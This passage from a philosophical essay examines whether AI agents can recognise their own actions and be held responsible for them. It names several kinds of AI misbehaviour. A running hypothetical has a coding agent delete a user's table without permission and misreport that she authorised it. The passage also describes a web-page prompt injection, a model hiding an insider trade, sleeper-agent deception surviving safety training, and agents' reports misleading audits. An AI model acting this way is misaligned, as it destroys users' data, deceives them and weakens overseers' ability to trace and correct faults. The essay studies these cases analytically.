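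A model can also write statements that nobody is asserting as true. In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) told GPT-4 to be a human girl called Lily and asked whether she could see out of her window. Lily described a few old trees and a squirrel that "seems to think it owns the place", though the prompt mentioned neither. Lily is what Goffman calls a figure, a character inside the statement, and nobody is claiming that the squirrel exists.

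Sun and Gualeni still do not count the model as the author. They argue that an author in the classical sense deliberately aims at an effect and takes part voluntarily, and that current models do neither. They place models between a puppet, which its puppeteer controls completely, and an actor, who interprets a role under a director. This standard is much stricter than asking whose processing produced the words, a test under which the squirrel is the model's.

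### What an agent does and what happens in it

Philosophers of action face a similar problem with movements instead of words. In 1978, Harry Frankfurt described the problem as explaining the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him" (quoted in the lecture notes *Mind and Reality*). On the standard account, an event is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way.

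David Velleman objected that this account leaves out the agent. An addict wants heroin, believes that his dealer has some, and goes to the dealer for that reason. A man offends a friend because of a desire he doesn't know he has. Beliefs and desires cause the behaviour in both cases, yet in an important sense neither man seems to be in charge of it. *Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". It rejects the search itself and proposes looking for the agent in the world she inhabits instead of among the causes in her head.

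Frankfurt argued that an action is fully the agent's own if the agent identifies with the desire behind it. At first he explained identification as wanting to be moved by that desire. The addict who hates his craving lacks this second-order desire. Gary Watson replied that people can feel alienated from their second-order desires too, so adding another level of desire does not explain identification.

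Velleman looked for a motive that agents cannot disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, since anyone who lost it would no longer be an agent. Critics suspect that this desire has to be impossible to lose and also settle which motive an agent acts on. A desire to act for some reason or other may meet the first requirement, but it doesn't meet the second. A desire to act for the best reason can meet the second, but people can lose it and remain agents.

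Frankfurt also gave a less demanding account of action, as movement that the agent guides and would correct if it went off course. A spider walking across a floor meets this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, starting with involuntary behaviour and rising to goal-directed activity like the spider's, then intentional action, and finally the autonomous acts of self-conscious people.

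Suppose Ana's agent reads a web page that contains the words "Delete the backups" and obeys. The agent guides the deletion, since it would try another command if the first one failed. But its developers trained it to follow its user and ignore orders in web pages, and it would probably have refused if it had recognised where the order came from. A learned rule about which instructions to follow works somewhat like a preference about which desires to act on, so the agent resembles the addict who acts on a craving he would rather resist. The comparison is loose, because nobody has shown that the model cares about the rule. But the example does show that an agent can guide an action that conflicts with its own standing policy.

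Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (April 2026), suggests another way to judge whether a system's goals are its own. People want both food and their friends' respect, so they have to weigh the two at a buffet. Someone who favoured food at one moment and respect the next, with no stable balance, would keep undoing their own work. Shea argues that agency comes in degrees, and that one measure is how well a system keeps its goals from undermining each other. This matters more as a system gets better at pursuing each goal. Ana's agent planned competently at every step, yet its deletion destroyed orders it had spent hours trying to preserve.

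### A causal test and its frame

In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition of an agent that doesn't refer to desires. As Miehling and colleagues report it, a system is an agent if it would act differently on learning that its actions had different effects.

Suppose the database company changes its delete command so that it only hides a table, and says so in the manual. If Ana's agent has to free up disk space and has read the manual, it will look for another command, so it passes the test. A timer that wipes the table at midnight will keep sending the old command, so it fails. The test doesn't require a system to know which past actions were its own, so a system can be an agent in this sense while disowning all its past actions.

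Kenton and colleagues point out that the result depends on which variables the causal model includes. A thermostat by itself wouldn't change if its switch began to cool the room instead of heating it. But if the model also includes the engineer, who would then have wired the thermostat the other way round, the combined system adapts. Similarly, a language model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, but its developers would have trained it differently if its outputs had had different effects.

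Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency always depends on a reference frame. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a prior choice, and the reference frame is the set of these choices. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having that temperature as its goal, so someone has to decide which goals are meaningful.

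The clearest case is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, where the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They also discuss a learning program whose boundary might or might not include its random-number generator. A language model has such a generator too. Suppose that at a crucial point Ana's agent gives a probability of 0.9 to deleting the table and 0.1 to asking her first, and the software happens to draw "ask".

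The same events can be described in two ways, depending on where we draw the system's boundary. If the boundary includes the generator, the system's output is "ask", and the system did the careful thing when it could have done otherwise. If the boundary includes only the neural network, the output is the pair of probabilities, which would be the same every time, and the generator outside the network turned them into a question. Ana might thank the system for its caution under the first description, but under the second she should worry about how strongly it leaned towards deletion.

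Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too strong, because a frame can be better or worse for a given purpose even if no frame is correct for every purpose. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't formally define a frame or settle how to choose one. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. For someone who wants to know how often the agent will delete tables, the network's probabilities are more useful than a single lucky draw.

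### An action that follows transplanted reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the text then becomes part of their input. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this text controls the action. They placed gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model received the whole maze but no record of its earlier moves. It reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down.

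Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision, A, with reasoning the model had written for another decision, B, where it had chosen a different move. They made 396 pairs, cut B's reasoning at roughly 10%, 50% or 90% of its length, and then forced the model to choose a move. At every cut, the model favoured B's move, giving it an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for A's.

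The transplanted text didn't always determine the model's move. At the latest cut, the model's top choice matched B's move in 68.9% of the pairs, compared with 98.5% in control cases where the prompt and the reasoning belonged together, so the maze in the prompt still had some influence. The model also had little chance to notice the mismatch, because the researchers required a move instead of letting it continue reasoning. In a second experiment, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, this sentence always changed its top choice. At 0.95 or above, it still did so 62.5% of the time.

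It is unclear whose move this is. The model produced it like any other move, by computing probabilities from the text in its context window. If agency is the capacity to select actions and adapt them, the model used that capacity as much as it usually does, though on misleading material. But the plan came from the inserted reasoning, which the researchers chose but did not write.

Whether the move is the system's own depends on what we count as the system. If the system is the model's parameters, both the reasoning and the move are its own, and the researchers only rearranged its work. If the system is the instance that faced decision A, the reasoning was inserted from outside, and the move carries out a plan that this instance never made. The second description seems better for most purposes, because it explains why the move suited a different position in the maze. So two runs can involve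 the same process and equally count as exercises of agency, even though the resulting move is the instance's own in only one of them. The difference is where the reasoning came from, which the model cannot reliably check.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and pursues his goals using notes and photographs. If somebody swapped one of Leonard's notes for another that he had written about a different man, he would still act deliberately on a note in his own handwriting.

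The written reasoning is not the whole cause of the model's moves either. Okcu and colleagues found that in ordinary runs, the model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its reasoning, often long before the text announced it. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction anyway.

### Objectives that someone supplied

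Most of an agent's goals come from other people, and a transplanted plan is an extreme case of this. Shkolnikov uses this point to question experiments in which models seem to deceive people for their own ends. In one, by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager at a simulated company. It traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its fictional boss, although nobody had told it to lie.

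Shkolnikov distinguishes two questions that such results tend to conflate, one of which is whether the model favours a false answer because it is useful. An experimenter can test this by comparing a useful lie, in which a manager who traded on the tip denies it, with a useless one, in which a manager who did not trade falsely confesses. A model that prefers only the useful lie is responding to the benefit of misleading someone. Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models found direct evidence that what the other party knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

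The other question is where the objective came from. If someone is told to read out a misleading script, the listener may be deceived, but the plan to deceive belongs to whoever wrote the script. In the trading experiment, the prompt supplied the role, the company and the pressure to perform, and changing the instructions changed how often the model made the trade. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments he examines, including this one, shows that a model developed a deceptive objective on its own. In some, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to deceive.

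Shkolnikov's criticism is fair for experiments that assign a character a motive and then treat the motive as the model's. But Shkolnikov also counts training as an outside source, and everything a model does comes from its training, its context or the random draw. By that standard, no experiment could show that an objective was the model's own. People would have trouble meeting it too, since they get many of their aims from parents and employers.

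It seems more useful to ask whether a system now holds an objective than whether it invented it. One sign would be that the objective persists when the prompt changes, even if the new prompt supplies a competing one. Some trained-in deception persists in this way. In the sleeper-agent experiments that Shkolnikov cites, it survived later safety training, so the model still had the objective even though its developers had supplied it. An objective that disappears when somebody edits the role description probably belonged to the role rather than the system.

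### The case against model agency

Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models fail a more basic test of agency. On their view, an autonomous agent makes and maintains itself, gets its norms from what it needs to keep existing, and is the main source of its exchanges with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions because it builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it since it would die without food, and it controls its own swimming. When a nurse moves a patient in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but is not its agent.

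A language model doesn't build or maintain itself, and its own activity doesn't change it. Its standards come from training, which scored its outputs against goals that people chose. It runs only when prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore call it an automaton that carries out operations rather than actions, though people can interpret those operations as purposeful.

They concede that a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can comfortably count language models as agents. They also concede that a model partly meets the third condition when developers connect it to tools and feed its outputs back to it, because it then becomes more of a source of its own behaviour. Coding agents like Ana's are set up this way.

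The strongest reply is that the test doesn't measure what most people want to know about software. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, the freedom to work out how to reach a goal, from autonomy in ends, the ability to set the goal. Barandiaran and Almendros require autonomy in ends. Ana's agent had only autonomy in means, and that was enough for it to pick the command that lost her orders.

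Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a different objection, that models are not committed to what they write. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because its reading means nothing to it, and Keshet thinks a model's sentences likewise mean nothing to the model. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Drawing tokens at random adds variety but doesn't make the output a decision that the model stands by.

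Keshet considers the reply that free choice needs only the right kind of causes, such as sensitivity to reasons. He accepts this standard but denies that models meet it, because statistical patterns govern what they write. This conclusion seems hasty, since those patterns could be how a network responds to reasons, much as activity in neurons is how people do. The maze experiment gives mixed evidence on whether models respond to reasons. The model changed its preferred move about six times per decision before settling, without anyone prompting it to reconsider. But it switched from a good move to a bad one (161 times) nearly as often as from a bad move to a good one (182 times), which doesn't look like careful weighing of reasons.

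Part of Keshet's technical case is also out of date. He writes that models learn from human text and that sampling plays no part in their training. But reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of post-training, scores text that the model itself has sampled. G. and Lindsey's experiments suggest that post-training also leads a model to treat its own words differently from other people's. Keshet claims that models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disavow an output. Models do disavow some outputs, such as prefills, and researchers can change those verdicts by altering the models' internal states. But the verdicts vary with the model's character and the wording of the question, so Keshet's claim holds up best on the point that the perspective is not unified.

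None of this shows that a model's words mean anything to it, which is Keshet's main concern, and no experiment on its outputs seems able to settle that question. His conclusion that models are not morally responsible also assumes that an agent is responsible only if it can take its actions as its own. People could accept or reject that premise whether or not they think language models are agents.

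## Whether responsibility requires knowing the act is one's own

A woman having an epileptic seizure may knock over a lamp and start a fire, and hardly anyone would blame her. Keshet uses seizures to illustrate his premise that only agents who can take their actions as their own are morally responsible. If the premise is right, an agent that cannot tell which actions are its own may not be a proper target of blame.

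Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, accept a similar premise but are more favourable to machines. By "responsible" they mean deserving praise or blame for the attitude to others that an action reveals. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if it controls the action and is aware of what it is doing.
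2. AI systems could, in principle, have this control and most of this awareness.
3. The awareness must include knowing the action as one's own.
4. Knowing this requires a de se representation, which represents oneself as oneself and which people express with "I".
5. Nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of what a system needs in order to have de se representations.

They conclude that whether AI systems can be responsible depends on the missing theory.

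### Control and awareness

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adopt an account of control on which an agent acts freely if it can recognise and respond to the reasons for and against what it is doing, including moral reasons. The agent doesn't have to deliberate. Someone who jumps into a river to save a child without thinking is still responding to a reason. The action can also have physical causes, like everything else in nature. People recognise that someone needs help from cues such as shouting and waving arms, which a machine could also notice.

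To be responsible, an agent has to be aware of the action, whether it is right or wrong, its consequences and the alternatives. A man who knows only that he is bending his finger does not know that he is pulling a trigger. The agent has to foresee only the consequences that a reasonable person would foresee, and it has to know of only one permissible alternative. It also does not have to keep all this in mind. An absent-minded driver is aware of pedestrians as long as the information is easy to call up and guides the steering.

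Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that machines could meet nearly all of these conditions. On their account, a belief is a state that supports inferences, leads to sincere reports and guides action. They also think the information only has to be available for reasoning and action, whether or not the system has experiences. Trading programs already predict some consequences better than people do. To represent right and wrong, a system would need only a function that takes an action and its circumstances and returns a verdict such as "permissible".

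The claim about right and wrong is the weakest of these, because a system could label actions correctly without understanding why the wrong ones are wrong. The two philosophers reply that if responsible agents express moral meaning as speakers express linguistic meaning, then a system that can hold an intelligible conversation, as GPT-3 could in 2020, may also be able to express moral meaning. But a system can talk fluently about promises without responding to the reasons for keeping them. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that moral agency does not require consciousness, but concludes that existing AI systems have only minimal moral competence because they lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons.

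Suppose Ana's agent could meet these conditions. It knew that it was deleting a table, and it could have asked her first. But it wrongly believed it had permission, and it did not know that the copy lacked two hundred orders. The clerk with the forged instruction is in much the same position, and we would ask whether he should have checked. Unlike the clerk, though, the agent had written the instruction itself. Its failure to recognise its own words gave it an excuse for the deletion, even if it knew that it was the one deleting the table.

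### Why a name is not enough

To show why the awareness must be de se, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller describe a woman called Marta, who believes that people with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, but the light is bad and she sees no change in the mirror. On her way to the cinema, she hears a neighbour shout that Marta is going out with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that she is that Marta, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but she is not to blame for it. To be blameworthy, she would have to know something she would express by saying "I am going out with COVID-19."

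In a second case, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, two robots, C3PO and R2D2, are in the same place. C3PO names aloud whatever matters there, while R2D2 only beeps. Each knows every fact about the place that someone could write in a book, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping, but neither can work out from these facts which robot it is. De se awareness therefore can't consist in having a tag or name that belongs only to oneself, since a system could know everything about the bearer of the name without knowing that it was the bearer. A person in C3PO's place would presumably know at once which one they were, which is one reason some philosophers connect de se representation with consciousness.

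Software agents could face this problem in practice. Suppose Ana's company runs two copies of her agent, and a shared log records that "agent-7" deleted the table. A copy that reads the log learns what agent-7 did, but not whether it is agent-7. Adding "You are agent-7" to its instructions helps only if the model takes "you" to mean itself.

### Whether there must be a self to be aware of

Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, accepts that a responsible agent must be aware of itself as the one acting, and argues that it must therefore have a self to be aware of. In Farina's example, Eva throws a cricket ball through a shop window. A recording of the throw may be enough to hold her legally responsible, at least in part. But if she did not know at the time that she was throwing the ball, her earlier desires and plans no longer explain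 the throw, and moral blame seems out of place.

Farina takes the least demanding kind of self that would be enough from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. This minimal self is a sense of ownership, the feeling that one's experiences are one's own, which a thirsty or sad person has without reflecting on it. It requires an ability to feel, which Farina associates with a living body, so Farina considers machines that contain living cells. In 2016 researchers built a swimming robotic ray from rat heart tissue and a gold skeleton and steered it with light. In 2021 others built xenobots, swimming robots made of frog skin cells.

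These machines are weak evidence. A light meter also responds to light, and Farina leaves open whether any of the machines has a sense of ownership. People may have this sense only because they have living bodies, but that would not show that every possible agent needs a living body to have it. A sense of ownership also doesn't settle who is acting. On Gallagher's reading, patients with inserted thoughts have this sense and still attribute the thoughts to someone else. This doesn't refute Farina's argument, which claims only that the minimal self is necessary, not sufficient, but it does mean that giving a machine a sense of ownership would leave most of the problem unsolved.

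### Acting without "I"

Some philosophers deny that there is a special first-person kind of thought for machines to lack. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) imagine that someone is about to shoot François, who ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes his belief "I am François" and his desire that nobody shoot *me*. Cappelen and Dever omit both and say he ducks because he believes that François is in danger, wants François to be safe, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks.

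A possible objection is that a waiter could have the same beliefs and desire without ducking. Cappelen and Dever answer with their "action inventory model", in which every agent has a range of actions it can perform and acts when an intention matches one of them. The waiter can't perform the action "François ducks", so the intention has no effect in him. They offer the model only to prove that action could work this way, not to explain how people act.

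In another of their examples, an absent-minded chief executive calls out "Beer!" and an assistant finds one and brings it. The executive doesn't need any idea where he or the beer is. A coding agent's model is in a similar position, with the harness acting as its assistant.

This is an argument about action, and an agent could act without first-person thoughts and still need them to deserve blame. But in their 2013 book, *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever also challenge the examples that philosophers have used to show that such thoughts are special. According to a review, they hold that the examples show only that replacing "I" with a name can make an explanation of an action false. Much the same happens with ordinary descriptions. Someone may know that the man in the grey coat is infected and still bring her husband to dinner, because she doesn't know that her husband is that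 man. Marta's excuse would then be of the same kind, and a machine could lack that excuse without having any special sort of thought. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller acknowledge that if this view and their own reasoning are both right, people's reluctance to treat AI systems as moral agents is probably unjustified.

It is unresolved whether explaining intentional action requires thoughts about oneself as oneself. Cappelen and Dever's *Understanding 'I'* reviews a book in which José Luis Bermúdez defends the special role of "I" against them. Morgan considers the question open in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, and finds the case much clearer for thoughts about the present. For example, knowing that a backup starts at noon won't make anyone act at noon unless they also know that it is noon now.

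Philosophers who think de se representation is special disagree about what it requires. Some explain it by conscious experience. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller object that this explains one mystery by a greater one, and describe an alternative that Sebastián has developed. Living things act to preserve the conditions that keep them going, and on this view the most basic de se representations get their content from their role in that self-maintenance. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why an AI system could not maintain itself, but Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model does not. A coding agent that saves its notes before its context window fills is preserving its task more than itself. On Sebastián's view, engineers would have to build a machine that works to keep itself in existence before they could make one that is responsible.

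### A mark that some models act on

The language-model experiments offer a partial test of these views. The information a model gets by comparing its words with a stored plan resembles the tags that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller rule out, because a system could have it without taking the words to be its own. Another instance with the same conversation would get the same result, but this matters less, since two hungry people can both think "I am hungry" and each be thinking about himself. A thought seems to be de se because of how the thinker uses it. A better test, then, is whether a model can use a fact about "whoever wrote this message" to decide what it should do itself.

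Li and colleagues compared how 25 open models internally represent the same message under different labels. In 13 of them, the representation under the assistant's label differed clearly from the one under the user's or the system's label, a difference the researchers call a self-index. All seven models that could identify which messages were theirs had a self-index. When the researchers edited six of these models so that the assistant's messages carried the user's pattern instead, the share of its own messages that each model identified as its own fell to 7% or less.

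They then had models play a guessing game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a secret number. A message announced that whoever had written it was the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message was under the assistant's label, and guess if it was under the user's label. Nobody asked the model who had written the message. The researchers made the edits only in the nine combinations of model, reasoning mode and instructions that had passed a check set in advance. In each, at least one edit changed the model's role in the expected direction, and no edit changed it the other way.

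Models that passed this test went from "the writer of this message is the setter" to acting as the setter. Marta fails to take this kind of step when she hears her name. Two other models could identify which messages were theirs but did not use this in the game, so for them the mark worked more like a tag. Keshet writes that there is no evidence that models attribute actions to themselves, but the game is some evidence that a few of them do.

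However, the self-index follows the turn label, regardless of who wrote the text. At most it represents "the assistant in this conversation", so it would presumably also mark a prefill. An agent can have a de se representation and still be wrong about which actions are its own, as people are when they believe they intended a stop that someone else forced. But nobody deserves blame for an act that was not theirs, even if they sincerely claim it.

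Whether the mark counts as de se depends on the theory. For Cappelen and Dever, a representation that leads to the right action may be all there is to look for. If de se representation requires consciousness, the game doesn't settle whether these models have it. If it requires self-maintenance, they probably don't.

### Blame after the agent is gone

John Locke tied accountability to a self that lasts beyond the act, which none of these arguments requires. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he treats "person" as a forensic term for assigning actions and their merit, and holds that a person extends back only as far as their consciousness of past actions does. If Socrates awake shared no consciousness with Socrates asleep, it would be unjust to punish the waking man for the sleeper's thoughts. Locke accepts that courts punish people for what they did while drunk and cannot remember,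 because courts can't tell real forgetting from pretence. On his view, an instance that reads about a deletion in a log has no more reason to answer for it than any other reader.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that whether someone is the same person who committed an act matters if we want to punish them for it, but not to whether the person who acted was blameworthy. An agent can deserve blame for an act even if it ceases to exist immediately afterwards, as an arsonist who dies in the fire does. So the end of a conversation does not by itself excuse an AI agent, though it may leave nobody who can apologise, learn from the mistake or accept a penalty.

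Whether an AI system can be blamed after it is stopped may depend on how it was stopped. Alexander and Simon discuss hypothetical future systems with legal rights in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), and do not think current language models qualify. They note that on many leading theories, a system survives suspension if its weights and state are preserved, but deletion destroys it. An agent suspended with both preserved could be available for blame later.

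Separating the questions works best for acts that take only a moment. Ana lost her orders because of two acts hours apart, the summary and the deletion. If one agent did both, it dropped her condition from the summary and then carried out its own unauthorised plan. If compaction ended one agent and began another, the first wrote a careless summary and the second followed what looked like an instruction. Each then seems less blameworthy than a single agent would have been. So whether an agent persists through compaction can affect how much blame anyone deserves, as well as who is left to receive it.

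### Character, judgment and regard

People respond to wrongdoing in several ways, some of which may not require a lasting self. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) proposes three distinct kinds of moral responsibility. The table follows the description in Talbert's 2016 review of Shoemaker's 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*.

| Kind | What others assess | What the agent needs | Fitting responses |
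|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Its character | Cares and commitments of its own | Admiration or disdain |
| Answerability | Its judgment in a particular case | The ability to weigh reasons for an act against reasons not to do it | Approval or disapproval |
| Accountability | Its regard for others | The ability to treat another's point of view as a source of reasons, or to feel with them | Gratitude or anger |

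A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. On Shoemaker's view, a psychopath's cruelty deserves disdain, but he is not a fitting target for the kind of anger that demands that he appreciate what he has done to others, because he cannot appreciate it.

Attributability doesn't require self-knowledge, since people can be vain without knowing it. Acts might be attributable to a model's weights or its default persona, because tendencies such as overclaiming recur across instances that share no memories. But it is unclear whether such a tendency shows that the model cares about anything.

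In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) denies that attributability is a form of responsibility. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a person does, but we don't call someone a coward because the disorder keeps her from visiting a friend in hospital. A model's habit of announcing success may likewise explain what it does without justifying moral criticism of the model.

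Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that an agent is answerable for whatever reflects its judgment about reasons. The agent need not remember those reasons, as long as it had some and others could reasonably expect it to defend them. A system that has lost its history could therefore still be answerable if its act reflected a judgment at the time. The evidence on whether models' acts do this is mixed. Written reasoning strongly influences a model's next move, but Claude also gave reasons for a word that a researcher had inserted. A later instance can explain the act from the log, much as a lawyer speaks for a client, but this doesn't show that the original instance weighed any reasons.

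Accountability is hardest for a short-lived system. In Shoemaker's account, to be angry with a wrongdoer is to demand that they take up the injured person's point of view and acknowledge the harm. If Ana is angry with the instance that deleted her table and a new one apologises, the acknowledgement may come from a system that did nothing to her. Talbert doubts that blame always needs a reply. People are angry with the dead, and with hardened criminals whom they never expect to listen. If that anger counts as blame, it can be fitting after the wrongdoer has gone, provided the wrongdoer was capable of regard for others when it acted.

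Smith also questions whether accountability is separate from answerability. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted that she wants something else. In another, he has several affairs. Shoemaker thinks George is only answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that he is answerable for both and that the affairs are worse. Even if Martha lost her temper over the flowers, nothing about George or his responsibility would change. If Smith is right, a system could be fully responsible for what it did as long as it made a judgment when it acted, however briefly it existed.

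### Norms without self-knowledge

Another approach avoids the question of self-knowledge by separating moral agency from responsibility. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view that Floridi calls "mindless morality". On this view, observers choose which features of a system's behaviour to measure and set a threshold. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. For Ana's agent, the threshold might be that it never deletes data without approval. The agent violated this, so her company could hold it accountable, in the sense of tracing the harm to it and repairing or replacing it, without deciding whether it deserved anything. This sense of "accountable" is much weaker than Shoemaker's, because it could also apply to a faulty lift.

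Semler similarly distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for their actions. But Semler sets stricter requirements and concludes that existing AI systems belong to neither group because they lack the mental states that intentional action requires.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes that a system is accountable if it has a strong enough commitment to the relevant norm, a test that does not depend on identifying mental states. An agent can be committed to a norm without always complying with it. For example, someone who does too little about climate change may still be committed to doing more if they accept criticism and try to improve. On this view, a committed agent that breaks a norm is open to blame, whereas a system with no commitment is incompetent.

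Fleig-Goldstein treats meta-reflection as the sign of commitment. This is the capacity to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when those resources change. Ana could test her agent by shrinking its context window. An agent committed to her condition might copy it word for word into every summary, or ask her again before deleting anything. An agent that protected the table only while her message remained in that window would have a weak commitment, if any. The strength of a commitment depends on which limits cause the system to fail, and Fleig-Goldstein leaves open which failures people should excuse.

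Engineers could run this test without a theory of "I", but Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone will soon be able to reliably find beliefs inside AI systems, partly because existing probes for truth can fail when a sentence is negated. The self-index that Li and colleagues found does not remove this doubt, because a mark on messages is far simpler than a belief about what one ought to do.

The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, whom Fleig-Goldstein quotes, holds that a committed agent must be prepared to criticise itself, or accept criticism from others, when it falls short. To do this, it has to recognise the failure as its own. It need not remember the act, because it could learn of it from a log, but it would have to accept that the log was about itself. A test that measures only how well the agent protects a norm when resources change would not show whether the agent could do this.

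## Tracing causes and dividing responsibility from outside the agent

An investigator can often establish what an agent caused without relying on the agent to recognise its own acts. If Ana's company kept a complete log of the job, she could see which program wrote the line about the table, which program moved it under her label and which command deleted the orders. She could then find which of these steps, if changed, would have saved the orders. The agent's claim that she had asked for the deletion would also be evidence, but it would be misleading.

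Agents' own reports can even make faults harder to trace. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, planted faults in a pipeline of six agents and had a language model trace each fault to its origin. When none of the agents' reports named the true origin, the model found it in 4.1% of cases using those reports and in 60.3% using the raw documentation of the same runs. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

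### When an outcome depends on an act

Courts often use the but-for test of causation, on which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes two cases that this test gets wrong. In one, an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. The forest would still have burned without the match, and likewise without the lightning, so neither counts as a cause under the test. In the other, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but her throw fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it.

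The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that handles both cases. It starts with a causal model, which is a list of variables and a rule for how each one depends on the others. In the forest example, the variables are the match, the lightning and the fire, and the rule is that the forest burns if there is a match or lightning. An act is a cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would depend on the act after some other changes. Without the lightning, the fire would depend on the match, so the match is a cause. The lightning is a cause for the same reason.

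Without a further restriction, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because whether the bottle breaks depends on his throw if Suzy doesn't throw. The definition therefore requires that, after the other changes, the act still produces the outcome even if the events between the act and the outcome stay as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If we remove Suzy's throw but keep that fact, the bottle doesn't break, so Billy's throw isn't a cause.

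### Counting the changes

On this definition, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of how close a cause came to making the difference by itself:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. If the act is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

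Suppose that eleven people vote and a candidate wins 11 to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making the vote 6 to 5, before one more switch could change the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 8 to 3, two others would have to switch first, so k is 2 and each majority voter's degree is 1/3. At 6 to 5, any majority voter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

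These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they can't serve as shares of responsibility. The six majority voters' degrees add up to 6, and the eleven unanimous voters' degrees add up to 11/6. A court would need another rule to divide damages.

### Blame and what the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that the analyst knows all the relevant facts, which the person who acted may not have known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the person should have expected, given their beliefs before acting:

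degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only rifle with live bullets. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose that, before deleting the table, Ana's agent gave a 5% chance that the copy had missed some orders. Deleting the table would destroy orders only in that case, so the agent's degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. That seems too lenient if the agent could easily have compared the tables. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by letting the analyst use the beliefs that someone ought to have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it's dangerous for people with high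 blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 on their actual beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. Comparing the tables would have made Ana's agent almost certain of the loss, so its degree of blame is close to 1 on the beliefs it ought to have had.

This calculation needs the agent's beliefs but no de se representation. It uses the probability that the agent gave to "deleting this table will destroy orders", and the analyst supplies the fact that this agent did the deleting. So it can give a high degree of blame to someone who didn't know that the act was their own. Suppose a marksman is certain that rifle 3 holds the live bullets but doesn't realise that he is holding rifle 3. The formula gives him a degree of blame of 1 for firing it, although Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would presumably excuse him, as they excuse Marta. Chockler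 and Halpern don't offer their measure as a theory of moral responsibility, and they deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, which they think moral judgments require.

### Three agents and a leaflet

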